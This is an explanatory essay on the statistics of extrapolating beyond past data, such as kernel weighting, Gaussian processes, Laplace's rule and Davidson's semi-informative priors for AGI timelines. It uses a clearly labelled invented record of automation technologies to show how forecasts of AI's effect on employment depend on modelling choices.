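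A forecaster has to choose which differences to record, since with enough features almost any target falls outside the data. Choosing the differences that could affect employment takes knowledge of how automation affects it. Chemists rely on expert judgement for the same purpose. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) also warns that when a model searches a molecule for fragments known to be harmful and finds none, the reason may be that its training data did not cover the molecule's fragments. A checklist of warning signs from past technologies has the same weakness when a forecaster applies it to AI.

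The cut-offs are conventions too. *A Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship for Human Plasma Protein Binding* applied four tests to the same 42 chemicals, and the tests rejected three, two, two and one of them. *Computer-Aided Strategy on 5-(Substituted benzylidene) Thiazolidine-2,4-Diones*, a drug-design study, sets the cut-off at 2.5 times the average leverage instead of 3. In the invented record, that lowers the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.5, so a technology at 11.5 per cent of hours, with a leverage of 0.54, passes with a multiplier of 3 but fails with 2.5. These choices matter near the edge of the data. At 30 per cent of hours, the range, leverage, nearest-case and density tests and Meyer and Pebesma's method all reject the target by a wide margin.

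A rejection means that there are no comparable past cases, not that the prediction is wrong. Meyer and Pebesma say that a large distance need not bring a large error. If the true chance of a lasting fall in employment levels off at 70 per cent beyond the edge of the invented record, the average of the three nearest cases, 67 per cent, is nearly right at 30 per cent of hours, even though the leverage, distance and density tests all reject the target there. A rejection also doesn't show whether the prediction is too high or too low, so someone who discards a model's forecast of disaster because AI is outside its domain has no more reason to feel safe than before.

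*Clueless AI* (Cao and Yousefzadeh, 2022) proposes using such warnings to prompt human review. Its example is a young, very well-educated immigrant who applies for a car loan from a lender whose automated system has never processed a similar applicant. The paper argues that the law should require the system to report that it is extrapolating, so that a loan officer can look at the case. It rejects the view that extrapolation is too common to be worth reporting, partly because Balestriero and colleagues found it almost universal at 100 features, and many data sets have fewer. The proposal makes sense for loans, where the officer can ask the applicant for more information, but a panel of experts on advanced AI would have little to consult beyond the history the model already used.

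### When the question is too far from the data

Under the OECD framework, a regulator should normally disregard a prediction for a chemical that is clearly outside the model's domain. The regulator can make an exception with a valid justification, for instance when no laboratory test is technically possible but someone still needs a number. Forecasters of advanced AI are nearly always in that position. In their 2007 reply to critics, King and Zeng list five possible answers for a researcher whose question is too far from the data.

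One option, always available, is to accept the uncertainty and report it. For the technology at 30 per cent of hours, the forecaster could publish all three estimates instead of choosing one: 40 per cent from the whole record, 67 per cent from the nearest cases and an impossible 278 per cent from the line. The range may be too wide to guide a decision, but it shows readers how much the estimate depends on the model.

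Another option is to collect observations closer to the target. An ecologist can sample sites in the Alps, and Meyer and Pebesma suggest using the dissimilarity index to choose them. But a forecaster can't sample economies in which AI already does 30 per cent of the work if none exist. Firms that automate early are a partial substitute, but workers who lose their jobs at one firm can look for work at another, which may not be possible when the whole economy automates at once. Waiting will also produce data, but the warning will come later.

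A researcher can also use theory to choose among the models. The political scientist James Morrow recalled a friend working out how the universe would look if light travelled at 30 miles per hour. The friend had no data near that case but could rely on the well-supported theory of relativity. In reply, King and Zeng accept the general point but say that few theories in political science imply a particular functional form (the shape of the curve a model assumes). They warn that when a theory is built on convenient assumptions, "I derived it from theory" means "I made it up". Economists do have theories of full automation, Restrepo's among them, but no past economy has been fully automated. The theories are therefore untested under those conditions, and researchers can only partly rely on them to choose a model for AI.

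King and Zeng recommend looking for other implications of the theory that are closer to the data. Suppose a forecaster believes that automation causes lasting unemployment when machines can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into. Then workers whose alternative occupations are being automated should already take longer to find new jobs than other displaced workers. Researchers can check this now. Finding no difference would cast doubt on the theory, while finding one would support it, though the effect might still be different across a whole economy. For advanced AI, this looks like the most productive of the five.

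The remaining option is to ask a different question that is closer to the data and still interesting. A forecaster could ask about a technology that automates 11 per cent of hours, or about employment in two years instead of twenty. The forecaster then has to keep readers from taking the answer as a forecast for 30 per cent of hours, which is probably what they wanted.

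## How similarity weights behave far from every past case

A forecaster who still wants a number for the technology at 30 per cent of paid hours may turn from regression to a similarity method, which averages past outcomes and gives closer cases more weight. That weighting is easy to defend, and the average can't come to 278 per cent. But the target is so far from every past case that the answer depends heavily on how fast the weights shrink with distance, and the past cases offer no evidence about that.

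### A weighted base rate

A kernel is a function that turns the distance between two cases into a weight. The most familiar one is the Gaussian, which has the shape of a bell curve:

w = exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance and h is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weight falls. With a bandwidth of 2 percentage points of hours, a past technology identical to the target has a weight of 1, one that is 2 points away has 0.61, and one that is 6 points away has 0.01. The forecast is the weight of the cases in which employment fell, divided by the weight of all cases:

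probability of a fall = Σ(w × outcome) / Σw

The outcome is 1 or 0, as in the regression. Statisticians call this similarity-weighted average of outcomes the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, after two researchers who introduced it independently in 1964, according to *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025). For a technology at 8 per cent of hours, it gives 56 per cent, compared with 64 per cent from the regression line and 67 per cent from the three nearest cases.

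*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) describes two kinds of base rate as extremes of the formula. Equal weights give the rate among all past cases, while weights of 1 for exact matches and 0 for all other cases give the rate in the narrowest class. The paper derives the formula from a few principles. The main one is that pooling two sets of records must give a probability between the probabilities from each set alone. For example, if one hospital's records give a probability of 20 per cent and another's give 30 per cent, the pooled records can't give 40 per cent.

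A weighted average may rest on many cases or on very few. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the effective sample size in 1965 to measure the precision lost through unequal weights, as *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025) explains. Statisticians also apply it to weights that correct a sample for a changed population. It is 10 for ten equal weights, and close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For a target at 5.5 per cent of hours, in the middle of the invented record, the weights add up to 4.96 and their squares to 3.54, so the effective sample size is 4.96²/3.54, or 6.9.

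### Collapse onto the nearest case

At 30 per cent of hours, the nearest past technology is 20 points away, so its weight is exp(−400/8), or about 2 in 10²². The other nine have even smaller weights, but the formula still gives a forecast because it divides one tiny number by another.

| Target (% of hours) | Raw weight of nearest case | Its share of all the weight (%) | Effective sample size | Forecast (%) | Forecast if the technology at 10% had caused no fall (%) |
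|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.97 | 20 | 6.9 | 36 | 35 |
| 10 | 1 | 33 | 4.0 | 74 | 41 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 76 | 1.6 | 96 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.000004 | 93 | 1.2 | 99.6 | 7 |
| 30 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 99.4 | 1.01 | about 100 | 0.6 |

The forecast of near certainty at 30 per cent comes from a single technology. If employment had recovered in that case, the same formula would have forecast the opposite with near certainty.

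The nearest case dominates when the target is far from every past case because the Gaussian formula squares the distance. The two nearest cases automated 10 and 9 per cent of hours. For a target of 11 per cent, they are 1 and 2 points away, and the nearer one has about 1.5 times the weight of the other. For a target of 30 per cent, they are 20 and 21 points away. They are still one point apart, but the difference between their squared distances has grown from 3 to 41, so the nearer case has 168 times the weight. It is hard to see why a technology that automated 10 per cent of hours should be 168 times as good a guide to AI as one that automated 9 per cent.

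With only one case on record, Billot and colleagues' formula gives that case's outcome a probability of 1 for any target. They call this result "quite extreme" and intend the formula for large databases. But a large database doesn't help if the kernel puts nearly all the weight on one case.

If there are many features, the weight can also end up on a few cases when the target comes from the same source as the data. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model*, analysed cases scattered evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. A vast number of cases share the weight when the kernel is wide, but only a few do when it is narrow. In one narrow-kernel example, with 200 features and about 485 million past cases, the formula treats each target as much less extreme than it is. It predicts roughly as if the target's value on the one combination of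 features that affects the outcome were 43 per cent of the true value. A model of technologies with two or three features is less exposed to this problem, but it has only ten cases.

Very unequal weights are common in practice. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026), which measures how much each past case contributes to a model, found that the Gaussian weights for a single target spanned many orders of magnitude. Its algorithms need whole-number weights, so it rounds them to eight levels, raising any that would become zero to the lowest level. If a forecaster rounded the weights of all ten technologies this way, the nearest would get a weight of 8 and the others 1 each, and the forecast at 30 per cent of hours would drop from about 100 to 65 per cent.

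### Kernels that fade slowly or stop

Inverse-square weights, 1/d², fall much more slowly with distance. Donald Shepard developed them as a Harvard undergraduate in the 1960s to estimate values between scattered measurements. At 30 per cent of hours, the nearest technology is 20 points away and the furthest is 29, so the nearest has only (29/20)², or 2.1, times the weight of the furthest. The effective sample size is 9.5 and the forecast is 47 per cent. As the target moves further away, the ratios between the ten distances approach 1, so the weights even out and the forecast moves towards the plain base rate of 40 per cent.

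That estimate looks more sensible than near certainty, but it is no better supported. It is mostly the figure the forecaster had before measuring any similarity. Shepard's method was also meant for interpolating between data points. According to *A Probabilistic ℓ₁ Method for Clustering High Dimensional Data* (2015), the target can't be too far from the data and should ideally lie within their convex hull.

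Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, use an exponential kernel, in which the weight falls with distance rather than squared distance. If the weight is exp(−d/2), each further point of distance multiplies it by 0.61. Moving the target further beyond the edge of the invented record therefore shrinks all ten weights by the same factor, and dividing by their sum cancels the change. The forecast is 74 per cent whether the target is at 10, 30 or 90 per cent of hours.

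Other kernels drop to zero at a fixed distance. If only technologies within 5 points of the target count, every weight at 30 per cent of hours is zero, and the formula comes to 0/0, which is undefined. Of all the results, this one best reflects the lack of evidence, but software has to return something. Rubix ML's *Radius Neighbors Regressor*, a tool in a programming library, returns "NaN" ("not a number"). The textbook definition in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) sets the estimate to 0 instead. That convention is harmless in a proof, but in the invented record a reader would take it to mean that AI has no chance of causing a lasting fall in employment, when there was no evidence on which to base an estimate.

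Even the Gaussian kernel can produce 0/0 on a computer. At 90 per cent of hours, the largest weight is exp(−800), which is too small for standard arithmetic to represent, so the computer rounds all ten weights to zero. Programmers can prevent this by dividing every weight by the largest one before adding them up. This restores the forecast of about 100 per cent, but it also removes an error that might have alerted someone to the problem.

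Whatever the kernel, an average with positive weights stays between the lowest and highest past outcomes, so it can't continue a trend. Gilboa and colleagues imagine many cases at each of four values of a feature, with rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. For a new case at the fifth value, 50 per cent seems plausible, but their formula can't go above 40. A straight line can, because outside the data it gives some cases negative weights. *Nonparametric estimation of the conditional distribution at regression boundary points* (2017) calls such weights indispensable for linear extrapolation. In the invented record, the regression forecast at 30 per cent of hours reaches 278 per cent because the technology at 10 per cent has a weight of 1.44 and the one at 1 per cent has −1.24. The squares of all the weights add up to 7.38, the target's leverage, so Kish's formula gives an effective sample size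 of 1/7.38, or 0.14 of a case. A result below one case suits a forecast this far from the data, although the formula is hard to interpret when weights can be negative.

### Methods that always find neighbours

The nearest-neighbour method fixes the number of cases instead of the distance, so with three neighbours its forecast stays at 67 per cent for any target beyond the upper edge of the record. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* says the method can cope with sparse regions better than a fixed radius can, by "latching onto farther away training data". This is useful where the record is sparse. Far outside the record, the method averages cases that have little in common with the target, and according to the same work, the estimate will then be inaccurate unless the outcome changes extremely slowly with the features.

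The effective sample size is now the number of neighbours the forecaster picked, and that choice matters as much as the kernel did. At 30 per cent of hours, the estimate is 100 per cent with one or two neighbours, 67 with three, 75 with four, 60 with five and 40 with all ten.

At the edge of the data, all the neighbours lie on one side of the target, which biases their average if there is a trend. *Orbital Torus Imaging* (2020), a study of the Milky Way, corrects for this by fitting a line through the neighbours and using its value at the target. This works well for small gaps, but it can give impossible probabilities for large ones. At 30 per cent of hours, the line through the three nearest technologies gives a probability of 1,117 per cent.

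An adaptive bandwidth widens the kernel where cases are scarce. If the forecaster sets the bandwidth equal to the distance to the third-nearest case, it is 22 points for the target at 30 per cent of hours. That is more than twice the span of the record, so all ten technologies get similar weights.

| Weights | Effective sample size at 5.5% of hours | Effective sample size at 30% | Forecast at 30% (%) |
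|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, bandwidth 2 | 6.9 | 1.01 | about 100 |
| Exponential, exp(−d/2) | 6.9 | 4.0 | 74 |
| Three nearest, equal weights | 3 | 3 | 67 |
| Inverse-square | 2.8 | 9.5 | 47 |
| Gaussian, adaptive bandwidth | 5.3 | 9.8 | 44 |
| Zero beyond 5 points (1 − d²/25 within) | 8.4 | none | none |

With inverse-square weights or an adaptive bandwidth, the effective sample size is larger for a target at 30 per cent of hours than for one in the middle of the record. It measures how evenly the weight is spread across the cases, so it is high when ten cases are equally irrelevant. Although a low value is a warning, a high value doesn't show that the estimate for a distant target is reliable.

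### Why the past cases cannot settle the choice

Gilboa and colleagues hoped to avoid leaving the choice of weights to the forecaster. They fix the general form of the kernel and keep the version with the smallest total squared error in cross-validation, with one case set aside at a time. Setting cases aside is essential because inverse-square weights become infinite at distance zero, so they reproduce every past outcome perfectly if each case can help predict itself. *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021) notes that, for such kernels in general, fit to the data can't show whether they smooth too much or too little.

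On the invented record, the Gaussian and exponential kernels have almost the same total error, 2.74 and 2.78, but the Gaussian kernel gives a forecast of about 100 per cent and the exponential one 74 per cent. Inverse-square weights do worse, at 3.24, though the test may not rule them out.

Prediction error on past cases can't show which weights to use for the target, because no two past technologies are more than 9 points apart and the target is at least 20 points from all of them. A hybrid with Gaussian weights up to 9 points and inverse-square weights beyond predicts every past case exactly as the Gaussian kernel does. Its error is therefore also 2.74, but its forecast at 30 per cent of hours is 47 per cent. A second hybrid, with Gaussian weights up to 9 points and zero beyond, has the same error but gives no forecast there because every weight is zero. More technologies between 1 and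 10 per cent of hours would not help, since they would add no pairs of cases 20 points apart.

Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) explain in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* that predicting in a region separate from the data needs a restriction from outside the data. If a model may take any shape, some version of it fits the data exactly and takes arbitrarily large values elsewhere. They still predicted how materials and fluids behave beyond a sharp change of state, using settings tuned only on data from one side. For a magnet, physical theory suggested restricting the model to a low-degree polynomial. Their kernel methods included Gaussian processes, which do not divide by the sum of the weights and so do not collapse onto the nearest case. The success of these methods is therefore no evidence for similarity averages. Forecasters also have no comparably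 strong theory of how the relevance of past technologies fades with distance.

### What to report beside the forecast

*Nonparametric estimates of pricing functionals* (2015), a paper on financial pricing, advises that kernel averages outside the convex hull "should be taken with extreme care, if not plainly discarded". Readers can follow that advice only if the forecaster publishes more than the percentage. Survey statisticians already do something similar. The software package *balance* (2023), which corrects unrepresentative samples, calculates the effective sample size to show how much the weights reduce precision.

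The raw weights are just as important for similarity forecasts. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out that multiplying every weight by the same constant changes neither the estimate nor the effective sample size, so both can look normal even when all the weights are tiny. The forecaster should scale the kernel so that an identical case would weigh 1, and report the total weight. At 5.5 per cent of hours the total is 4.96, equivalent to about five identical cases. At 30 per cent it is 2 × 10⁻²². Inverse-square weights can't be scaled this way because an identical case would have infinite weight, and an adaptive bandwidth inflates the total. For those methods, the forecaster should compare the distance to the nearest past case with the usual distance between neighbouring past cases.

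The forecaster would then report a Gaussian forecast of about 100 per cent for the technology at 30 per cent of hours, based on an effective sample of 1.01 cases with a total weight of 2 × 10⁻²². They would also report that the nearest case is 20 points away, whereas neighbouring cases in the record are 1 point apart. They should add that the forecast would be 0.6 per cent if the nearest case had had the opposite outcome, and 47 per cent with inverse-square weights.

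## When a model returns to its prior

A similarity average divides by the total weight, so it can produce a confident forecast from a total of 2 × 10⁻²². Gaussian-process regression uses the same kind of kernel but does not divide by the total. It is a Bayesian method, so the forecaster starts with a prior (the probabilities assigned before looking at any data) and updates it using past cases. When the target is far from every past case, those cases barely change the prior, and the forecast stays close to it.

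### From a prior mean to a forecast

Suppose that every share of paid hours has an underlying chance of a lasting fall in employment. Nobody observes this chance, only whether a fall happened. Before looking at the record, the forecaster puts the chance at 40 per cent for every share of hours (the prior mean), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The kernel then sets how strongly the chances at two different shares are correlated:

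correlation = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two shares and ℓ is the length scale, which controls how fast the correlation fades with distance. With a length scale of 3 points, technologies 3 points apart have a correlation of 0.61. *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* (Wilson and Adams, 2013) formally defines a Gaussian process as a collection of variables, any finite number of which jointly follow a normal distribution. A normal distribution is a crude choice for probabilities because it allows values below 0 and above 1, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

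If the record held only the technology at 10 per cent of hours, after which employment fell, that single yes-or-no outcome would be weak evidence about the underlying chance of a fall. The variance of the outcome is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Uncertainty about the underlying chance accounts for 0.2², or 0.04, and luck for the other 0.20. The forecast for an identical technology would therefore move 0.04/0.24, or one sixth, of the way from the prior mean of 40 per cent to the outcome, which counts as 100 per cent. That raises the forecast to 50 per cent. For a different technology, the 10-point move is multiplied by the correlation. At 13 per cent of hours the correlation is 0.61, so the forecast would be 0.40 + 0.61 × 0.10, or 46 per cent.

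With ten cases the calculation also has to allow for neighbours that carry much of the same information:

predicted mean = m + k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

predicted variance = v − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

The prior mean is m, the prior variance is v (0.04), and y lists the past outcomes. k* lists the covariance of the target with each past case, which is their correlation times v. K contains the covariances among the past cases, and σ²I adds the variance due to luck (0.20) to each case. In both formulas, the past cases affect the result only through k*. When every entry of k* is close to zero, the predicted mean is close to m and the predicted variance is close to v.

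| Target (% of hours) | Correlation with nearest case | Forecast (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 53 | 16 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 51 | 18 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 43 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 40 | 20 |
| 30 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 40 | 20 |

At 30 per cent of hours, the forecast is 40 per cent with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 79 per cent, the same as before the forecaster looked at the record. A similarity average with the same kernel and length scale gives 99 per cent because it follows the nearest case.

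*Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) calls a model's return to its prior "mean-reversion" and illustrates it with a model fitted to 15 noisy points from a wave that follows a sloping line. Far outside the range of the points, the predictions return to the prior mean of zero, although the true curve keeps its slope.

A forecast's uncertainty range matters as much as the forecast itself. Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024), in *Inference at the data's edge*, compare Gaussian processes with kernel regularised least squares, which fits almost the same curve and also returns to the average away from the data. But the uncertainty estimates from kernel regularised least squares are calculated as if the fitted curve were correct. Since that curve always returns to the average, the confidence band gets narrower the further the target is from the data. Two forecasters could therefore both publish 40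 per cent for the technology at 30 per cent of hours, with the Gaussian process giving a range that covers most of the possible values and kernel regularised least squares giving almost no range.

### Kernels that carry a pattern forward

A Gaussian process returns to its prior only if its kernel makes the correlation fade with distance. A forecaster who uses a linear kernel instead assumes that the chance follows a straight line of unknown slope. If the line passes through 40 per cent at the centre of the record and any slope is equally plausible beforehand, the forecast at 30 per cent of hours is 278 per cent, the same impossible figure as the regression's. If the forecaster instead expects slopes of around 5 percentage points, up or down, per point of hours, the forecast is 161 per cent, which is still impossible, with a standard deviation of 86 points.

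A periodic kernel makes cases similar when they are at the same stage of a cycle, however far apart they are. With a cycle of 10 percentage points of hours, a technology at 30 per cent counts as a repeat of the one at 10 per cent. That would make no sense for automation, but it suits monthly sales, where next December should resemble last December.

Cho and colleagues show how much can depend on this choice. They used seven years of monthly data on background checks for handgun buyers to predict what would have happened without the US Supreme Court's *Heller* ruling of June 2008, which affirmed an individual right to keep guns for self-defence. For Vermont, a kernel with a yearly cycle and a linear trend made many of the later figures look unexpectedly high. When they replaced the linear trend with a quadratic one, the predicted range became so wide that they could no longer rule out ordinary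 growth. They describe the choice between the two trends as an assumption "from outside the data".

Even a subtle change of kernel can matter. *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice* (2021) searched for small kernel changes that would push a prediction across a decision threshold. It found one for a point outside the data, even though typical curves drawn from the prior looked much the same under both kernels. A forecaster comparing those curves by eye would have had no reason to prefer either kernel.

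A forecaster can choose a prior with more evidence by learning it from other histories. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates both the prior mean and the covariances from earlier runs of the same kind of process. For example, the method can predict a machine-learning model's final performance from how earlier models improved after their first few rounds of training. It needs histories that continued past the point the current one has reached. Thousands of training runs meet this requirement, but in the invented record no economy has passed 30 per cent of hours automated by a single technology.

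Other popular models also extrapolate in fixed ways, which their users may not think of as assumptions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) summarises them. Tree models predict a constant beyond their last split. On the invented record, the best-fitting single split is between 8 and 9 per cent of hours, and it gives every technology above it a 100 per cent chance of a fall. The next-best split, between 6 and 7 per cent, gives 75 per cent. Neural networks built from the common "ReLU" units, whose output is flat up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, extrapolate linearly. If a final step converts the result to a probability, that probability usually approaches 0 or 1 as the target moves further from the data.

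Training several networks and comparing their predictions helps only if the networks extrapolate differently. Gaussian processes at least widen their intervals, but the kernel determines by how much. In Lawal and colleagues' tests, the choice of kernel changed the share of outcomes inside the intervals by up to 47 percentage points.

### Is 40 per cent an honest "don't know"?

The case for returning to the prior is that it correctly shows how little the record contributes. If the technology at 10 per cent of hours had caused no fall, the similarity average would have reversed, while the Gaussian process would have stayed at 40. Readers can tell that the ten technologies have added nothing because the spread is the same before and after the data.

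But the 40 per cent is the base rate of the same record that is supposed to be uninformative here. *Optimising Inflationary Features the Bayesian Way* (2021), a cosmology paper, notes that the prior mean is often a constant such as the average of the data. A forecaster who does this and then reports that "the model returns to 40 per cent" has assumed that a technology unlike any on record carries the average risk of those on record. Someone who thinks that workers could not find new jobs at 30 per cent of hours might start with a prior mean of 80 per cent, and the same formulas would return 80 per cent.

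The spread has the same weakness. Cho and colleagues set it from the variance of the observed outcomes and acknowledge that the variance may be different in the region they want to predict. Even an interval as wide as 1 to 79 per cent implies that a chance above 90 per cent is very unlikely, and nothing in the record supports that.

Whether the model returns to its prior depends on the units. The record runs from 1 to 10 per cent of hours, a span of 9 points, and the length scale of 3 points is a third of that. In doublings, the record spans 3.3, and the target of 30 per cent is only 1.6 beyond its edge. If the length scale is again a third of the span, the correlation between the target and the nearest case is 0.36 instead of 2 in 10¹⁰. The forecaster has to decide whether to treat going from 10 to 30 per cent as a change of 20 points or as a tripling, which is a judgement about how automation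 affects employment.

A prior meant to favour no outcome still depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes. With no past cases above 10 per cent of hours, a forecaster could treat "lasting fall" and "no lasting fall" as equally likely and give a lasting fall a 50 per cent chance. If the forecaster instead treats a lasting fall, a temporary fall and no fall as equally likely, the chance of a lasting fall is only 33 per cent, even though the forecaster knows nothing more.

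### Laplace's rule and the length of the record

The best-known attempt to start from ignorance when estimating the chance of an event that has never happened is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise and that, before the first day, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n sunrises in n days, the chance of another is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the base rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

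The rule applies equally to a breakthrough that has not yet come. If each year has the same unknown chance p of success, the chance of n years without success is (1 − p)ⁿ. Its average over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). For n + m years without success, the average is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more years pass without success after n have already done so, and subtracting this from 1 gives

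chance of success in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

Suppose a research field has sought a breakthrough for 70 years without success. Under a supposedly neutral prior, the chance that it succeeds in the next 15 is 15/86, or 17 per cent. Someone else might say that the search began with the first labour-saving devices, 4,000 years ago, which makes the chance 15/4,016, or 0.4 per cent. The two forecasts use the same facts and the same prior, but they differ by a factor of more than 40 because they start counting at different dates.

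The rule also gives even odds of success on the first trial, however long a trial lasts. The chance of success within the first ten years of research is therefore 91 per cent with yearly trials, 83 per cent with two-year trials and 99 per cent with monthly trials. A prior meant to express ignorance thus implies that almost any ambitious project should succeed within a decade. The choice of unit matters less after a long run of failures, but the high initial probability still inflates later forecasts.

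### Davidson's priors for artificial general intelligence

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to repair Laplace's rule and use it to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that AGI has not arrived. He asks what that person should believe. Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years to 2020, gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

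Davidson replaced the rule's hidden assumptions with four inputs that the forecaster has to choose. One is the date from which to count failures. Another is the definition of a trial. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, and the number of "virtual successes" controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the formula becomes

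chance of success in the next m trials = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson preferred 300, which gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or a 4 per cent chance by 2036. Sixty-four years of failure then lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so the forecast depends mostly on the prior. Davidson based the prior on four reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability, per year | Davidson's view of its value |
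|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100 | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

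The evidence is thin. The top row relies on 11 successful projects, with a median completion time of 75 years, and leaves out projects that failed. The limit in the second row assumes two transformative developments in all of history. Davidson called each of these arguments "fairly weak" and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a probability of 1.5 to 9 per cent by 2036.

A low first-trial probability makes the starting date less important. To deal with very early dates, Davidson also weighted years by technological progress, which gives ancient years less weight because technology advanced slowly then. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as only 139 modern years, and including it lowers the forecast from 4 to 3 per cent. Without the weighting, the forecast would fall to 0.2 per cent. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of the 4,000-year record, but it adds knowledge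 about history to a prior that was supposed to need none.

The definition of a trial matters more. When Davidson counted each 1 per cent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, the central estimate rose to 8 per cent. It rose to 15 per cent when a trial was a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, because Davidson expected computing to become cheaper and spending to grow, so that many trials would occur before 2036. Davidson gave 30 per cent of the initial weight to each of the three definitions and 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI can never be built. The resulting probability of AGI was 8 per cent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and 20 per cent by 2100.

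Allowing for impossibility exposes another flaw in Laplace's rule. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson imagined someone who starts with a 20 per cent belief that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace. Because the rule gives early success such a high probability, the lack of AGI by 2020 would have raised belief in impossibility above 90 per cent, leaving the chance of AGI by 2036 under 2 per cent. With a lower first-trial probability of 1/100, belief in impossibility rises only to 29 per cent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is higher, at 6.3 per cent.

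The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed the report before publication, began *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the framework, argued that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, which would make the prior useless. This objection is strong because the forecast depends more on the first-trial probability than on any other number, and nobody can observe it. Davidson conceded that knowing AGI had not arrived by 2020 may have pulled the preferred range too low.

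The model also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, as if AGI had been as likely in 1957 as in 2020. Davidson tested alternatives in which researchers must complete several steps in turn. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about 50 years their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the original model's. This agreement offers only limited reassurance because the alternatives contained no information about how many steps remained.

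By design, the framework leaves out how capable AI systems have become. It can account for faster growth in research or computing, but it counts a system that performs most of the tasks in the definition as one more failure. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 would drop from 8 to 4.6 per cent, mostly because fewer years would remain. AI advanced rapidly in those years, but a forecaster who kept to the framework would have lowered the estimate. Davidson had warned that the result was only a starting point, to be combined with evidence about progress.

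The 2036 deadline has not passed, and a single outcome could not refute an 8 per cent forecast anyway, but opinion has moved against long timelines. In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI endangers humanity, wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had promoted badly wrong timelines, and that conceding a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 had added to the damage by making an urgent danger sound remote. One reply defended the funder for acting on the possibility that AGI was near when most people thought it was far off. Another comment recalled that a different Open Philanthropy forecast had a median about 30 years away, that the semi-informative priors had implied significantly later dates than that forecast, and that a later report by Davidson, based on trends in computing, had implied significantly earlier ones.

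## Covariate shift and the loss of overlap

A Gaussian process falls back on its prior far from its data and makes almost no use of the past cases there. Importance weighting uses the past cases but gives some more weight than others, so that together they resemble the cases to be forecast. Statisticians use it under covariate shift, where new cases have a different mix of features from past ones but the relationship between features and outcome is unchanged. For example, a hospital whose patients are getting older faces covariate shift if a 70-year-old has the same risk today as ten years ago.

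### Reweighting the past

Each past case with features x gets the weight

w(x) = density of target cases at x / density of past cases at x

When cases fall into a few groups, the densities are the groups' shares of the cases. In the invented record, five of the ten technologies automated up to 5 per cent of hours, and the other five automated more. Employment fell after one technology in the lower group and three in the upper group. Suppose a government expects 20 of the next 100 technologies to fall in the lower group and 80 in the upper, and wants to know how many of the 100 will cause a lasting fall in employment.

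The lower group makes up 20 per cent of the targets and 50 per cent of the record, so each of its past cases gets a weight of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Each case in the upper group gets 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The weighted rate of falls is (1 × 0.4 + 3 × 1.6)/10, or 52 per cent, compared with an unweighted base rate of 40 per cent. The weighted rate is correct if the rates within the two groups still hold, because in 100 target technologies, 20 per cent of the 20 in the lower group and 60 per cent of the 80 in the upper group add up to 52 falls.

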